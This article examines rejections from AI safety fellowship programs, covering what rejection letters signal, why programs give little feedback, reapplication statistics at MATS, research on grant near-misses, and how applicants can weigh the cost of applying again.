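| Test or interview from a stream, but no ranking | 15.0% | +0.50 (69th) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Waiting list | 2.9% | +0.73 (77th) | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Offer | 5.7% | +1.00 (84th) | 2.6 | 5.6 |
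| Rejection at an unknown stage | 94.3% | −0.06 (48th) | 0.92 | 0.84 |

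## What programs tell the people they reject

An applicant can use the ratios above knowing only how far the application got. A rejection letter could also explain the decision, but few programs give a reason, and many applicants look for one in sentences sent to everyone who was rejected.

### A collection of rejection letters

CalEA, an Effective Altruism Forum user who runs a fellowship in Lisbon, compared rejection letters for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. CalEA gathered letters that colleagues had received, asked organisations for others, and used Anthropic's Claude to look for common traits. The first version covered 20 organisations, and a September 2026 update brought the total to more than 25, including MATS, SPAR, MARS, Pivotal and GovAI, as well as introductory courses and a careers service.

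The survey is useful but not rigorous. The letters came from people CalEA knew and organisations willing to help, and many organisations contributed only one letter. CalEA gives rough proportions instead of counts and doesn't describe any check on Claude's reading of the letters. It kept the letters private out of respect for the organisations that wrote them.

CalEA argues that most programs send everyone the same letter although rejected applicants fall into four groups with different needs.

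| Group | Why the program said no | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Good enough, but there was no place | A direct referral to another program |
| Needs more skill | Not ready for a program at this level | A general letter pointing to easier programs and courses |
| Wrong track | Suited to governance but applied for technical work, or overqualified | A referral to the right track or to a job |
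| Long shot | Unlikely to fit even with more training | A general letter with resources |

The table leaves out people who can't get a visa, live in the wrong place or aren't free on the dates. CalEA mentions them but sets them aside because their rejection has nothing to do with talent. The table's groups also overlap, since the same person might be on the wrong track at one program and a near miss at another.

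Almost every organisation told applicants in every group to reapply. CalEA points out that this is poor advice for someone with a technical mind who has just been rejected from a communications fellowship. Almost half recommended BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and many recommended 80,000 Hours, a careers service. Most people who apply to advanced programs have heard of both, and CalEA describes the advice as frustrating for someone who has already finished BlueDot's courses. Many organisations also advised applicants to publish their work, which CalEA thinks is more useful. A few sent only generic sentences, with almost no feedback or resources.

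### Better letters

MATS sends different rejection letters at different stages. One of CalEA's colleagues reached the third stage and received very long comments on their work test, with resources chosen for their project. Language models wrote much of this feedback.

ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, the most of any organisation in the collection. They share a structure, but the details depend on the reason for rejection. ML4Good invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers, puts near misses on a waiting list, and directs people on the wrong track to a better one. Another version is for people who are too young or at the wrong point in their careers. Once the letters are written, someone only has to choose between them.

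Lateral Workshop sends its top rejected applicants a separate email saying they came close. SPAR also sends a separate notice to the top 10 percent. Horizon, which places people in policy work in Washington, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop there and gives them $400 in credit for application reviews.

Constellation explained in its letter what it looks for and what successful applicants had done to stand out, and tailored its advice to different tracks and levels of experience. The letter's lead author replied to CalEA's post asking for suggestions. MARS followed up about a month after its rejection with more information and encouragement. A program could easily automate this kind of follow-up.

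### Reading a letter

Applicants can't judge how strong their applications were from a sentence that a program sends to everyone it rejects. The MATS fellow who had trouble with proctoring software reports that rejections generally expressed disappointment at not finding a match and admiration for the fellow's profile, which the fellow found nice to hear but a bit hollow.

Two rejection templates that CalEA later wrote with Claude's help illustrate the problem. Applicants who get the long-shot template read that there were many more strong applicants than places, and that the decision isn't a judgement of their potential. The near-miss template differs only in adding that they were among the strongest applicants. A disappointed long shot could easily take the first message as a sign of having come close.

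Applicants can judge each sentence in a rejection by whether the program could have sent it to everyone. A comment on a particular experiment in the proposal is specific to the applicant, and so is a claim about rank. An invitation to Horizon's workshop is especially believable because Horizon has to pay for each person it invites.

"Fit" is an especially suspect reason for a program to give. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports an experiment with 7,837 people whom an Indian staffing company had rejected. The company texted some that the chosen candidates were "closer matches", texted others that the chosen candidates were "better qualified", and gave the rest no reason. It assigned the messages at random, so the stated reason had no connection with the real one. Women who received the "fit" message were more likely to apply again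 than other women, and about as likely as men. The wording made no significant difference to men.

Bapna and colleagues recommend that employers cite fit when appropriate. If programs follow that advice because it keeps people applying, many rejection letters will cite fit when the problem was skill. At programs where mentors choose for their own projects, fit often is the real reason, but an applicant should still want a detail, such as the skill the project needed.

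A special notice for near misses also makes an ordinary rejection worse news for applicants who know the notice exists. Suppose SPAR accepts 18 percent of applicants and sends its notice to the highest-scoring tenth of the rest. In the model from the last section, with r at 0.5, a rejection with the notice multiplies the odds of being at the 95th percentile rather than the median by about 1.5. A rejection without it multiplies them by 0.54, compared with 0.63 if everyone rejected got the same letter. These figures are only illustrative, since SPAR's mentors decide separately and it's unclear how SPAR identifies its top 10 percent.

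### Evidence outside the letter

Much of the useful evidence arrives before the letter does.

| Event | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program contacts the applicant's referees | At MATS and ERA, the application passed the first round | Whether a mentor has read it |
| A test score arrives | How the applicant did on that task | How others did, and how much selectors cared |
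| A mentor sets a further test or holds an interview | Someone involved in the decision wanted to know more | Whether the applicant did badly or others did better |
| A stream the applicant didn't choose gets in touch | A mentor thought the applicant suited the project | Whether that mentor had a place |
| The program offers a place on the waiting list | Selectors would accept the applicant | How many people are ahead |
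| Several weeks pass without news | Very little | Almost everything |

The applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS heard nothing for several weeks after the second stage and assumed their chances were low. They then received an interview invitation, and an offer within days of the interview.

An invitation to interview is stronger evidence of a program's interest when the interview takes more staff time. After the first round at ERA, yeedrag recorded answers to a prompt without an interviewer, and later spoke to a person for an hour. ERA can invite many people to record answers without using much staff time, so the live interview was much stronger evidence of interest.

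Applicants should also check who made the decisions in their round. MATS first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. An early rejection from an older round therefore reflected a stream's judgement, while one from summer 2026 usually came from a language model's marks and a formula, so rejection letters from different rounds may not be comparable.

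Administrative mistakes are not evidence about the applicant. When MARS rejected yeedrag in the second round, its email exposed the names of everyone else it had turned down in that round. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence accidentally sent out invitations, then sent two rejections a week apart.

### Why programs give so little feedback

Programs have far more applicants than staff. MATS turned down 2,077 people in summer 2026. At ten minutes each, individual comments would have taken about 346 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. OSV, a funder, receives a couple of thousand applications for 30 fellowships and grants, according to its *Why We Don’t Offer Individual Feedback On Applications*. It says individual comments usually wouldn't help because many of the applications it rejects are good.

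*Reflections on applications rejections and feedback*, by someone who has assessed applications for AI Safety Camp, explains why selectors often can't easily give a rejected applicant a specific reason. Programs that admit everyone who meets a fixed standard can tell applicants exactly which requirement they missed. When places are limited, selectors skim for the best few applications and read those closely, and most of the others are rejected because nothing in them stood out. Sometimes the selector has a vague bad impression, which would sound harsh in writing and which another selector might not share. The post recommends giving individual reasons where there is a fixed standard, and elsewhere a general account of how strong the competition was and what it took to get in.

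This defence works well for a mentor with a hundred applications and two places, but less well for a cut made by score. MATS had five marks and a relevance figure for each empirical applicant in summer 2026, so it could have sent people their own numbers with very little effort. Someone with high marks for skill and the lowest relevance figure would have seen that they had chosen distant streams. The British Home Office's *How can I get feedback on my application?* describes much the same arrangement. Applicants rejected at the first sift get a score for each element but no comments, and the department tries to give written feedback after interviews. A program might reasonably worry that people would learn to write for the formula, but it could publish less about how it calculates the marks.

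Legal risk is another reason to withhold feedback. One commenter on CalEA's post warns that in some countries, individual feedback could expose an employer to legal claims if it suggests unlawful discrimination. However, Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022) note in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* that European data protection law provides for a right to an explanation, which may cover employers who screen applications automatically. It's unclear whether this right would apply to a research fellowship.

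The same commenter suggests giving more feedback to people who get further, since they have invested more and have more to gain. In summer 2026, 393 people got a test, an interview or a ranking from a MATS stream but no offer. Giving each of them ten minutes of feedback would have taken about 66 hours. People rejected earlier could get a description of strong and weak answers. In the commenter's example, strong candidates explained the main ideas clearly and used them to identify risks, impacts and a sensible order of steps. Weaker candidates spotted two or fewer of the key issues, or didn't connect them to any impact. Applicants who kept a copy of their answer can then compare it with both descriptions.

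*Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* reproduces a general feedback email that a recruiter sent to people rejected for a director's job at ENAIS, a European AI safety network. The recruiter wrote that the strongest candidates tended to have experience building up the AI safety field in particular, and to live in Europe or be willing to move there. Some candidates were rejected because they had no experience in this field, despite a more impressive record than the recruiter's, and others because they had worked for less than about three years. Several recipients said they appreciated the email.

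Applicants who receive a general rejection email have to guess which of the listed reasons applies to them. An overconfident applicant can blame living outside Europe, and an underconfident one can assume that every reason applies. Recruiters could fix this by ticking boxes as they read each application, then telling each applicant the one or two reasons that mattered most.

### How people respond to explanations

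Rejected applicants say they want reasons. Olckers and colleagues surveyed 141 people who had used an Australian jobs site, and only 29 percent said an employer had explained a rejection. Of the 130 who described their ideal explanation, 53 percent wanted to know why they had failed and 27 percent how to improve. Thirteen asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". Just over 40 percent said they wouldn't apply again to an employer that had given no explanation. Only about 1 percent of the nearly 13,000 people the researchers emailed responded, and the most annoyed were probably the most likely to answer.

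However, getting a reason can hurt. In *Explanations for selection decisions*, Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett (1999) asked students to imagine being rejected. Personal information about the decision made the process seem fairer but lowered the students' opinions of themselves, and a sensitive tone strengthened both effects. In one of the two studies in *Applicant reactions to rejection* (2011), performance feedback reduced rejected people's well-being. *Selection Fairness and Outcomes* (Schinkel, van Vianen and van Dierendonck, 2013) followed real applicants and found that rejected applicants felt best when they thought the outcome was unfair.

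These results are a reason to be careful about judging rejection letters by how applicants feel afterwards. Someone who thinks the outcome was unfair can keep a high opinion of themselves, whether or not it is accurate. A lower self-assessment is more accurate for an overconfident applicant and less accurate for an underconfident one, and none of these studies separated the two groups.

Better explanations do keep people trying. Aaltonen and Wattal (2025), in *Not Good Enough, but Try Again!*, studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, before and after it improved the notices it sends when it rejects a newcomer's first question. Notices that explained the reason more clearly raised the share who came back by about 21.7 percentage points. The site gained because more people stayed, but the study found no evidence that individuals then asked better questions.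 People lose much less when a question is rejected than when a fellowship application is, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that feedback can encourage people without teaching them much.

### Comments written by a language model

The comments that MATS sent to CalEA's colleague would take people a lot of work to write, but language models make them easy to produce. How useful they are depends on what the applicant uses them for.

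Model-generated comments can be useful as criticism of the text. An applicant told that a proposal has no control experiment can reread it and check, regardless of where the comment came from. A self-taught applicant with no supervisor may never have received a page of specific criticisms before.

MATS's model-written comments are much weaker as evidence of why the mentors said no. Suppose a mentor liked a proposal but had only two places. A model asked to comment on it would probably still mention a missing control, so the comment hardly helps the applicant tell whether the work was weak or the mentor ran out of places. The comment would be better evidence if the model had worked from the mentor's notes or the graders' marks, but MATS doesn't appear to have described what it gave the model. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often such comments match the selectors' real reasons.

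Applicants can check how much a program's comments add by asking a language model to criticize the same answer, if the program's rules allow it. If its criticism covers much the same points, the applicant could have got most of the feedback without the program. A model asked for faults will usually find some, so it also helps to have it criticize a good published proposal for comparison. Points that appear only in the program's comments are the most likely to come from a person or a marking scheme.

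A mentor's own comments are better evidence of the reason for a rejection, but selectors disagree so often that the comments mostly show what one person thought. The same criticism from two mentors who hadn't seen each other's notes deserves much more weight.

### Recommendations for near misses

The MATS fellow proposes that programs back up their compliments by writing letters of recommendation for applicants who impressed them but whom they couldn't admit. The letter would set out the applicant's specific strengths and main weaknesses, explain why there was no offer, and recommend that other programs speed up their review. The program would attach the applicant's answers and name someone to contact. The fellow says that if selectors wouldn't be comfortable writing this about an applicant, they shouldn't write it.

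Feedback is most useful when it contains specific claims that someone else can check, such as "reproduced the main result of a published paper in five hours and found an error in it." "Impressive profile" is too vague to check. Specific claims are also more useful to other programs. Selectors often disagree about who is best overall, but a mentor who needs a fast engineer can use a report of fast engineering even if it comes from a mentor who needed a mathematician.

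Writing letters only to applicants who were nearly accepted would take little time. At half an hour each, letters to the 63 people on the MATS waiting list in summer 2026 would have taken about 32 hours.

The harder problem is coordination. The program that writes a letter does the work, but the applicant and whichever program reads it get the benefit. Letters are also of little use until other programs agree to read and trust them, so no program gains much by going first. The fellow thinks only the big programs (MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellows program) could make such letters normal. Programs also compete for the best applicants, so when they narrowly reject someone promising, they have some reason to keep that person for their own next round.

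CalEA proposes a more direct version, in which programs pass near misses and wrong-track applicants straight to each other. It argues that if a program trusts another's graduates, it should also trust that program's selection. But CalEA doubts that programs would rely on each other's judgement or have time to arrange transfers. It also notes that people adjust their applications to each program, which makes it hard to see where they would fit best. A shared database of rejected applicants is already in development, though CalEA isn't sure it complies with data protection law.

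Some organisations already share applicants' data. Astra uses MATS scores, and a commenter on CalEA's post has been invited to apply for jobs after agreeing to let organisations share their data. More sharing would save everyone time, but it could also pass one program's mistake on to the next. Letters that report only strengths and are sent only with the applicant's consent would avoid most of this harm, but they would leave out the weaknesses that make the fellow's version believable.

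Someone who was narrowly rejected after an interview can ask the mentor for a reference. A mentor who agrees is vouching for the applicant by name, which is better evidence of their ability than any compliment in the rejection letter. A refusal, or no answer, is weak evidence, because mentors are busy and may barely remember a half-hour conversation.

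## Reapplying after a rejection

Most rejection letters invite the applicant to try again. MATS says that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. It doesn't say how often it accepts them, but its summer 2026 records show how returning applicants compared with first-timers.

### Second attempts at MATS

| Group | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream | Share ranked (95% range) | Average composite score |
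|---|---|---|---|---|
| All returning applicants | 567 | 86 | 15.2% (12.5 to 18.4) | 1.93 |
| All first-timers | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% (5.2 to 7.5) | 1.51 |
| Returning, reached empirical mentors | 278 | 72 | 25.9% (21.1 to 31.4) | 2.51 |
| First-timers, reached empirical mentors | 513 | 75 | 14.6% (11.8 to 17.9) | 2.44 |

In the table, returning applicants were 2.4 times as likely as first-timers to appear on a mentor's list, and still 1.8 times as likely among the empirical applicants who had reached the mentors. The ranges don't overlap in either comparison, and the gap grows from 9 percentage points in the first to 11 in the second. These figures don't support the MATS analyst's claim that most of the gap comes from the early stages and that mentors don't see the two groups very differently.

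On the empirical track, about 49 percent of returning applicants reached the mentors, compared with 31 percent of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Among the applicants who reached them, mentors chose returning applicants at 1.8 times the rate of first-timers, so their choices contributed at least as much to the overall gap as the earlier screening did. The two groups had almost the same average composite score by then, so the mentors must have been responding to something the composite barely captures, such as better answers to their questions, a stronger test, or a name they remembered from the last round.

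### Why returning applicants did better

Some returning applicants had probably improved since their last attempt by finishing a project or taking part in another program. Others may only have learned to fill in the application form better. Weaker applicants may also have given up, which would make the returning group stronger even if nobody had improved.

The last explanation could account for the whole gap, but only if weaker applicants gave up much more often than strong ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 first-time applicants are strong and have a 30 percent chance of getting onto a mentor's list, while the other 900 have a 3.5 percent chance. Mentors would list about 6.2 percent of them and reject 70 strong applicants and about 870 others. If four in five of the rejected strong applicants reapply, but only one in twelve of the others, mentors would list 15 percent of the returning group,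 as MATS found. If half of the strong ones and a quarter of the others reapply, mentors would list only 7 percent.

How much dropping out matters also depends on how many people a program accepts. *Tipping the Scales* (Bird, Godbe and colleagues, 2025) examined 330 applications to one American plastic surgery training program. In that year's national match, 64 percent of the 289 new applicants got a place somewhere, but only 29 percent of the 41 repeat applicants did. When a field takes most newcomers, the people still applying a year later are mostly those every program rejected. MATS rejects about 94 percent of applicants, so nearly all of its strong applicants can apply again. Returning applicants may therefore have an advantage at MATS that they don't have at programs that are easier to get into.

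The summer 2026 form asked only whether people had applied before, so the analyst didn't know which round they had applied to or how far they got. The analyst recommends recording both. MATS could then compare people who returned with people who had the same earlier result and didn't return, which would show how much dropping out matters. It could also score each person's old and new forms with the same rubric. Higher marks without better test results would suggest that people had mainly learned to fill in the form.

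In *Better luck next time*, Frisancho, Krishna and colleagues did something similar with records of Turkey's university entrance exam. They estimated how much students learned between attempts, accounting for the fact that retakers aren't a random group, and found large gains, especially among less advantaged students. Exam scores are easier to compare across attempts than applications are, but MATS can at least link a person's applications across its recent rounds, because it lets people who applied earlier in 2026 sign in and pre-fill the form.

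### People who just missed a grant

Studies of research grants offer better evidence on how rejection affects people. Some funders score proposals and fund those above a cut-off, so researchers can compare applicants on either side of it, as Thomas-Walters proposes doing for AI safety programs.

Researchers studied junior scientists who had applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, who had been alike beforehand on everything the researchers measured. A year later, the near-miss group had 11.2 percent fewer people still active in the NIH system, and the gap was as large in the seventh year. But among the near misses who stayed, 16.1 percent of papers from the first five years were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3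 percent of the winners' papers.

If the weaker near misses had quit, those who remained would look better without having improved. The researchers tried to account for this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, and the researchers concluded that an early failure seems to improve those who persevere.

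Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. They found the same pattern among people who applied again, but think selection causes it. Rejected researchers may tend to reapply only when their work is going well, while winners reapply regardless. A simulation in which failure had no benefit produced a similar result, and removing the weakest winners doesn't correct for this selection. When Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the funding line, including people who never reapplied, winners and rejected applicants had similar citation rates. One of the paper's referees also pointed out that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to produce the whole effect.

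So there is little good evidence that rejection itself makes people better researchers. The MATS figures have the same weakness, since they include only people who reapplied.

The evidence that applicants who narrowly miss out give up too often is stronger. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent doctoral graduates who had applied for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Of those who had narrowly won, 59 percent later applied for a mid-career grant and 26 percent got one, compared with 40 percent and 10 percent of those who had narrowly lost. The difference in applications wasn't due to people leaving academia or moving abroad.

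Among those who applied, 44 percent of earlier winners and 25 percent of earlier losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent would have got a mid-career grant. By this estimate, applying less often accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point gap in the share of each group who got one. The winners had not produced more papers or citations, so most of the rest may reflect the prestige of the first grant or the time it gave them to write a better proposal. Traag and colleagues found a much smaller gap near the funding line, 20 percent against 18 percent, and attribute it mainly to rejected people applying less. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost nothing.

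A second attempt can also succeed without making much difference later. *Lasting Effects of Retaking College Admission Exams* (Frisancho, Gallegos and González, 2026) compares Chilean students who just missed the cut-off for their preferred degree in 2010 with those who just made it. Just missing it made students 4.3 percentage points more likely to retake the exam. Those who retook it because of the near miss raised their scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation and got better places. Fifteen years later, they had graduated at the same rate as similar students who hadn't retaken the exam, from degrees with much the same expected earnings. A research fellowship may matter more to a career than a slightly better university place, so the finding may not carry over fully.

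### What to change before the next attempt

An applicant learns something new from a second result only if the application or its reviewers have changed. Someone who sends MATS the same résumé, referees and essays will probably get similar marks. The pre-filled form saves time but makes it easy to resubmit an answer that has already failed.

For applicants rejected in the early stages, the most useful change is to do new research. The applicant who wrote *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) had been rejected in earlier rounds. They wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but decided the bigger problem had been a lack of exciting AI safety research on their résumé. In the summer 2024 round, 12 of the 40 mentors invited them to interview and five accepted them. Mentors were most interested in two projects, a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models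 and work at METR, which tests how well AI models can act on their own. They asked much less about the applicant's software engineering and a survey paper. The applicant answered written questions for 13 mentors, but only three of those interviewed them. The other nine interviews were with other mentors, including one whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer.

The applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort, by contrast, had no AI safety research on their résumé and thought their essay was the main reason OpenAI's team interviewed them. Essays probably matter more when there is little else to read. Self-taught applicants can seldom get a job at METR before the next round, but they can publish a small experiment and base an essay on it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests that people who doubt they have anything worth publishing may produce something better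 than they expect.

Choosing streams that fit better may be quicker. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the autumn applicant recommends applying to three to five streams instead of nine, and regrets writing about 1,000 words for a team whose work didn't excite them. They also advise proposing an experiment that the original paper doesn't suggest, on a subject few other applicants will choose. New tracks can also help. In autumn 2026, MATS added one for biosecurity and one for founding organisations, so a biologist whose experience seemed far from the summer's empirical streams now has a closer match.

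Applicants can also replace a referee, ideally with someone who has supervised their research. They usually can't see the old referee's letter, so they won't know whether it was the problem. *Paving a Path Forward After an Unsuccessful GI Fellowship Match*, a guide for doctors who didn't get specialist training, says that a stronger letter can sometimes make a significant difference. It also suggests asking the program directors who interviewed the applicant what to improve.

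A different program will have different reviewers. Another referee of the grant study by Traag and colleagues remarked that researchers often conclude from one result that a whole agency likes or hates their work, though different people will probably review their next proposal. This also applies to mentors at MATS, but less to its central screen, where every applicant on a track has faced the same rubric.

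These changes take time. MATS runs three rounds a year, so one deadline can follow another within three months, while the doctors' guide allows seven or eight months for improving an application. Someone with a full-time job would struggle to finish and publish a project in three months, so an applicant who was rejected at the first stage may do better to skip a round. Someone who narrowly missed out after an interview has less to fix and can reasonably reapply at once, since the next mentors may need different people.

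### What another application costs

Pivotal published a calculator to help people decide whether to apply to its fellowship. Its examples fit this formula:

value of applying = chance of a place × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − hours × value of an hour

One of Pivotal's examples is an early-career professional with a 10 percent chance of a place. She would give up £16,000 in salary for a stipend of £7,500, and she values the career benefits and the good she could do at £10,000. A place would leave her £1,500 better off, so a 10 percent chance of one is worth £150. The example adds a token £10 for what she learns by applying. Three hours of her time at £60 an hour cost £180, so the expected value of applying is minus £20. If she finishes in two hours, it is plus £40.

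The result depends heavily on the £10,000, which is a guess. If she valued the benefits at £12,000, a three-hour application would be worth £180. Pivotal's other example is an undergraduate with a 2 percent chance who gives up only £3,000 of part-time earnings. Applying is also worth £180 to him, and he would break even with a chance of about 0.6 percent.

The discouraged applicant had several objections to the calculator. One was that chances vary widely, so most people should enter a figure well below Pivotal's 3.5 percent average. This matters more to the professional than to the undergraduate. Another was that many people already send as many applications as they can, so applying to Pivotal replaces an application to another program rather than an evening off. That other application might have had a better chance and therefore provided more information, especially if it led to an interview.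 Having several likely offers at once would also let the applicant compare them.

Pivotal replied that few people spend all their time on applications, and that what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours of filling in forms. That is a fair answer for someone with a good job, but less convincing for someone choosing between six fellowships that run at the same time.

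The applicant also said that repeated rejections are demotivating. Pivotal answered that people who find applying very unpleasant can put a higher price on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. At that price, the undergraduate's four-hour application would be worth minus £540. But the higher price accounts only for how unpleasant it is to apply, not for how a rejection affects later decisions. Judging by near misses in other fields, that effect may be large.

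yeedrag's log for one season shows what applications cost in practice.

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| MARS | About 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Final interview offered, then declined |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | One work test, no offer |

The offer that took yeedrag the least time, from ERA, required 3.5 hours, about a sixth of the 22 hours spent on MATS, the longest application that ended in rejection. ERA's process also included an hour-long interview that made yeedrag think harder about AI safety, while 13 of the MATS hours went on answers for particular streams. But the 3.5 hours may understate the work behind the ERA application, because yeedrag could reuse answers polished during the four hours spent on the general MATS form. The long applications also took more time partly because yeedrag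 kept advancing to later stages.

The time other people spend applying to MATS varies just as much. The applicant with five acceptances in 2024 logged 31 hours. The autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 and thought 24 would have been enough, with 2 for the form, 4 for tests, 12 for stream answers and 6 for interview preparation. Most people never reach the stages that take the most time, so at the rates applicants reached each stage in summer 2026, someone following that 24-hour plan would spend about nine hours on average.

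Neither the log nor the calculator includes what people put off while they wait. A Chilean student who retakes the exam starts university a year late. Someone who turns down a job in case MATS accepts them next time may lose far more than nine hours of work. The autumn applicant had a place on a master's course and gave it up only after the offer arrived.

### When to stop, switch or aim lower

It helps to set a limit on reapplying before the next result arrives, because people react differently to losing. Buser and Yuan (2019), in *Do Women Give Up Competing More Easily?*, found that girls who missed the second round of the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad were less likely to compete again a year later, while boys were not. Two equally good applicants may make different choices if they decide whether to stop based on how the last rejection felt.

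The earlier model gives a rough idea of how long to keep applying. With three MATS rounds a year and independent results, an applicant at the 95th percentile would have about a 47 percent chance of at least one offer within a year and 72 percent within two. A median applicant's chances would be 10 and 19 percent. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors in judging an applicant repeat across rounds. Two years is a reasonable limit for someone who has reason to think they are strong, but a median applicant would need to improve a good deal to make six attempts worthwhile.

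How far an applicant got should affect the next step more than the number of rejections.

| Results so far | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| One early cut | Fix what the form left out, then reapply |
| Several early cuts, with new work each time and suitable streams | Apply to less selective programs, and return after a finished project |
| Reached mentors but no interview | Reapply with fewer, closer streams |
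| Interview or waiting list | Apply to the next round |
| Weak on one track, with better tests or comments on another | Switch tracks |
| Good work already under way, but no offers | Stop applying, or apply only when it is cheap |

CalEA's post includes a grid that can help with the second row by sorting programs by track and by how ready an applicant should be. MATS, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship are at the top. SPAR, ARENA, ERA, Pivotal, MARS and AI Safety Camp are one level down, and introductory courses such as BlueDot's are below them. The lowest level has no selection and includes reading groups, writing in public and Apart Research's hackathons.

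CalEA used Claude to fill in the grid and admits that the placements are debatable. One commenter called it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp on the same level as ERA, and suggested separating part-time unpaid programs from full-time paid ones. Acceptance rates support the commenter, since ERA seems to be far more selective than SPAR and more selective than MATS. An applicant moving down from MATS should look at each program's figures, because some programs on the second level are no easier to get into.

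Switching tracks makes sense when the evidence points to a particular alternative. Applicants usually need to start at a lower level in a new track, so someone who switched after every rejection would always be competing as a beginner.

An applicant who stops applying doesn't have to leave the field. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate who had been rejected from every fellowship and summer position asked what was wrong. One reply came from a specialist with considerable experience in AI safety who advises decision-makers at large technology organisations. Politicians had cited the specialist's work in parliament twice in the previous year. Yet the specialist had applied for every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years without being accepted. They suggested that a good candidate can be at the wrong career stage or in the wrong place.

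The specialist's account is anonymous, and most people with five years of rejections don't have a career like that. But it does show that someone can work in AI safety without ever getting a fellowship. The specialist advised continuing to apply, also looking for work outside the effective altruism community, and accepting that an offer may never come. For someone already doing the work, another application is worth a few hours if the program offers something the job doesn't, such as a mentor or time for research.
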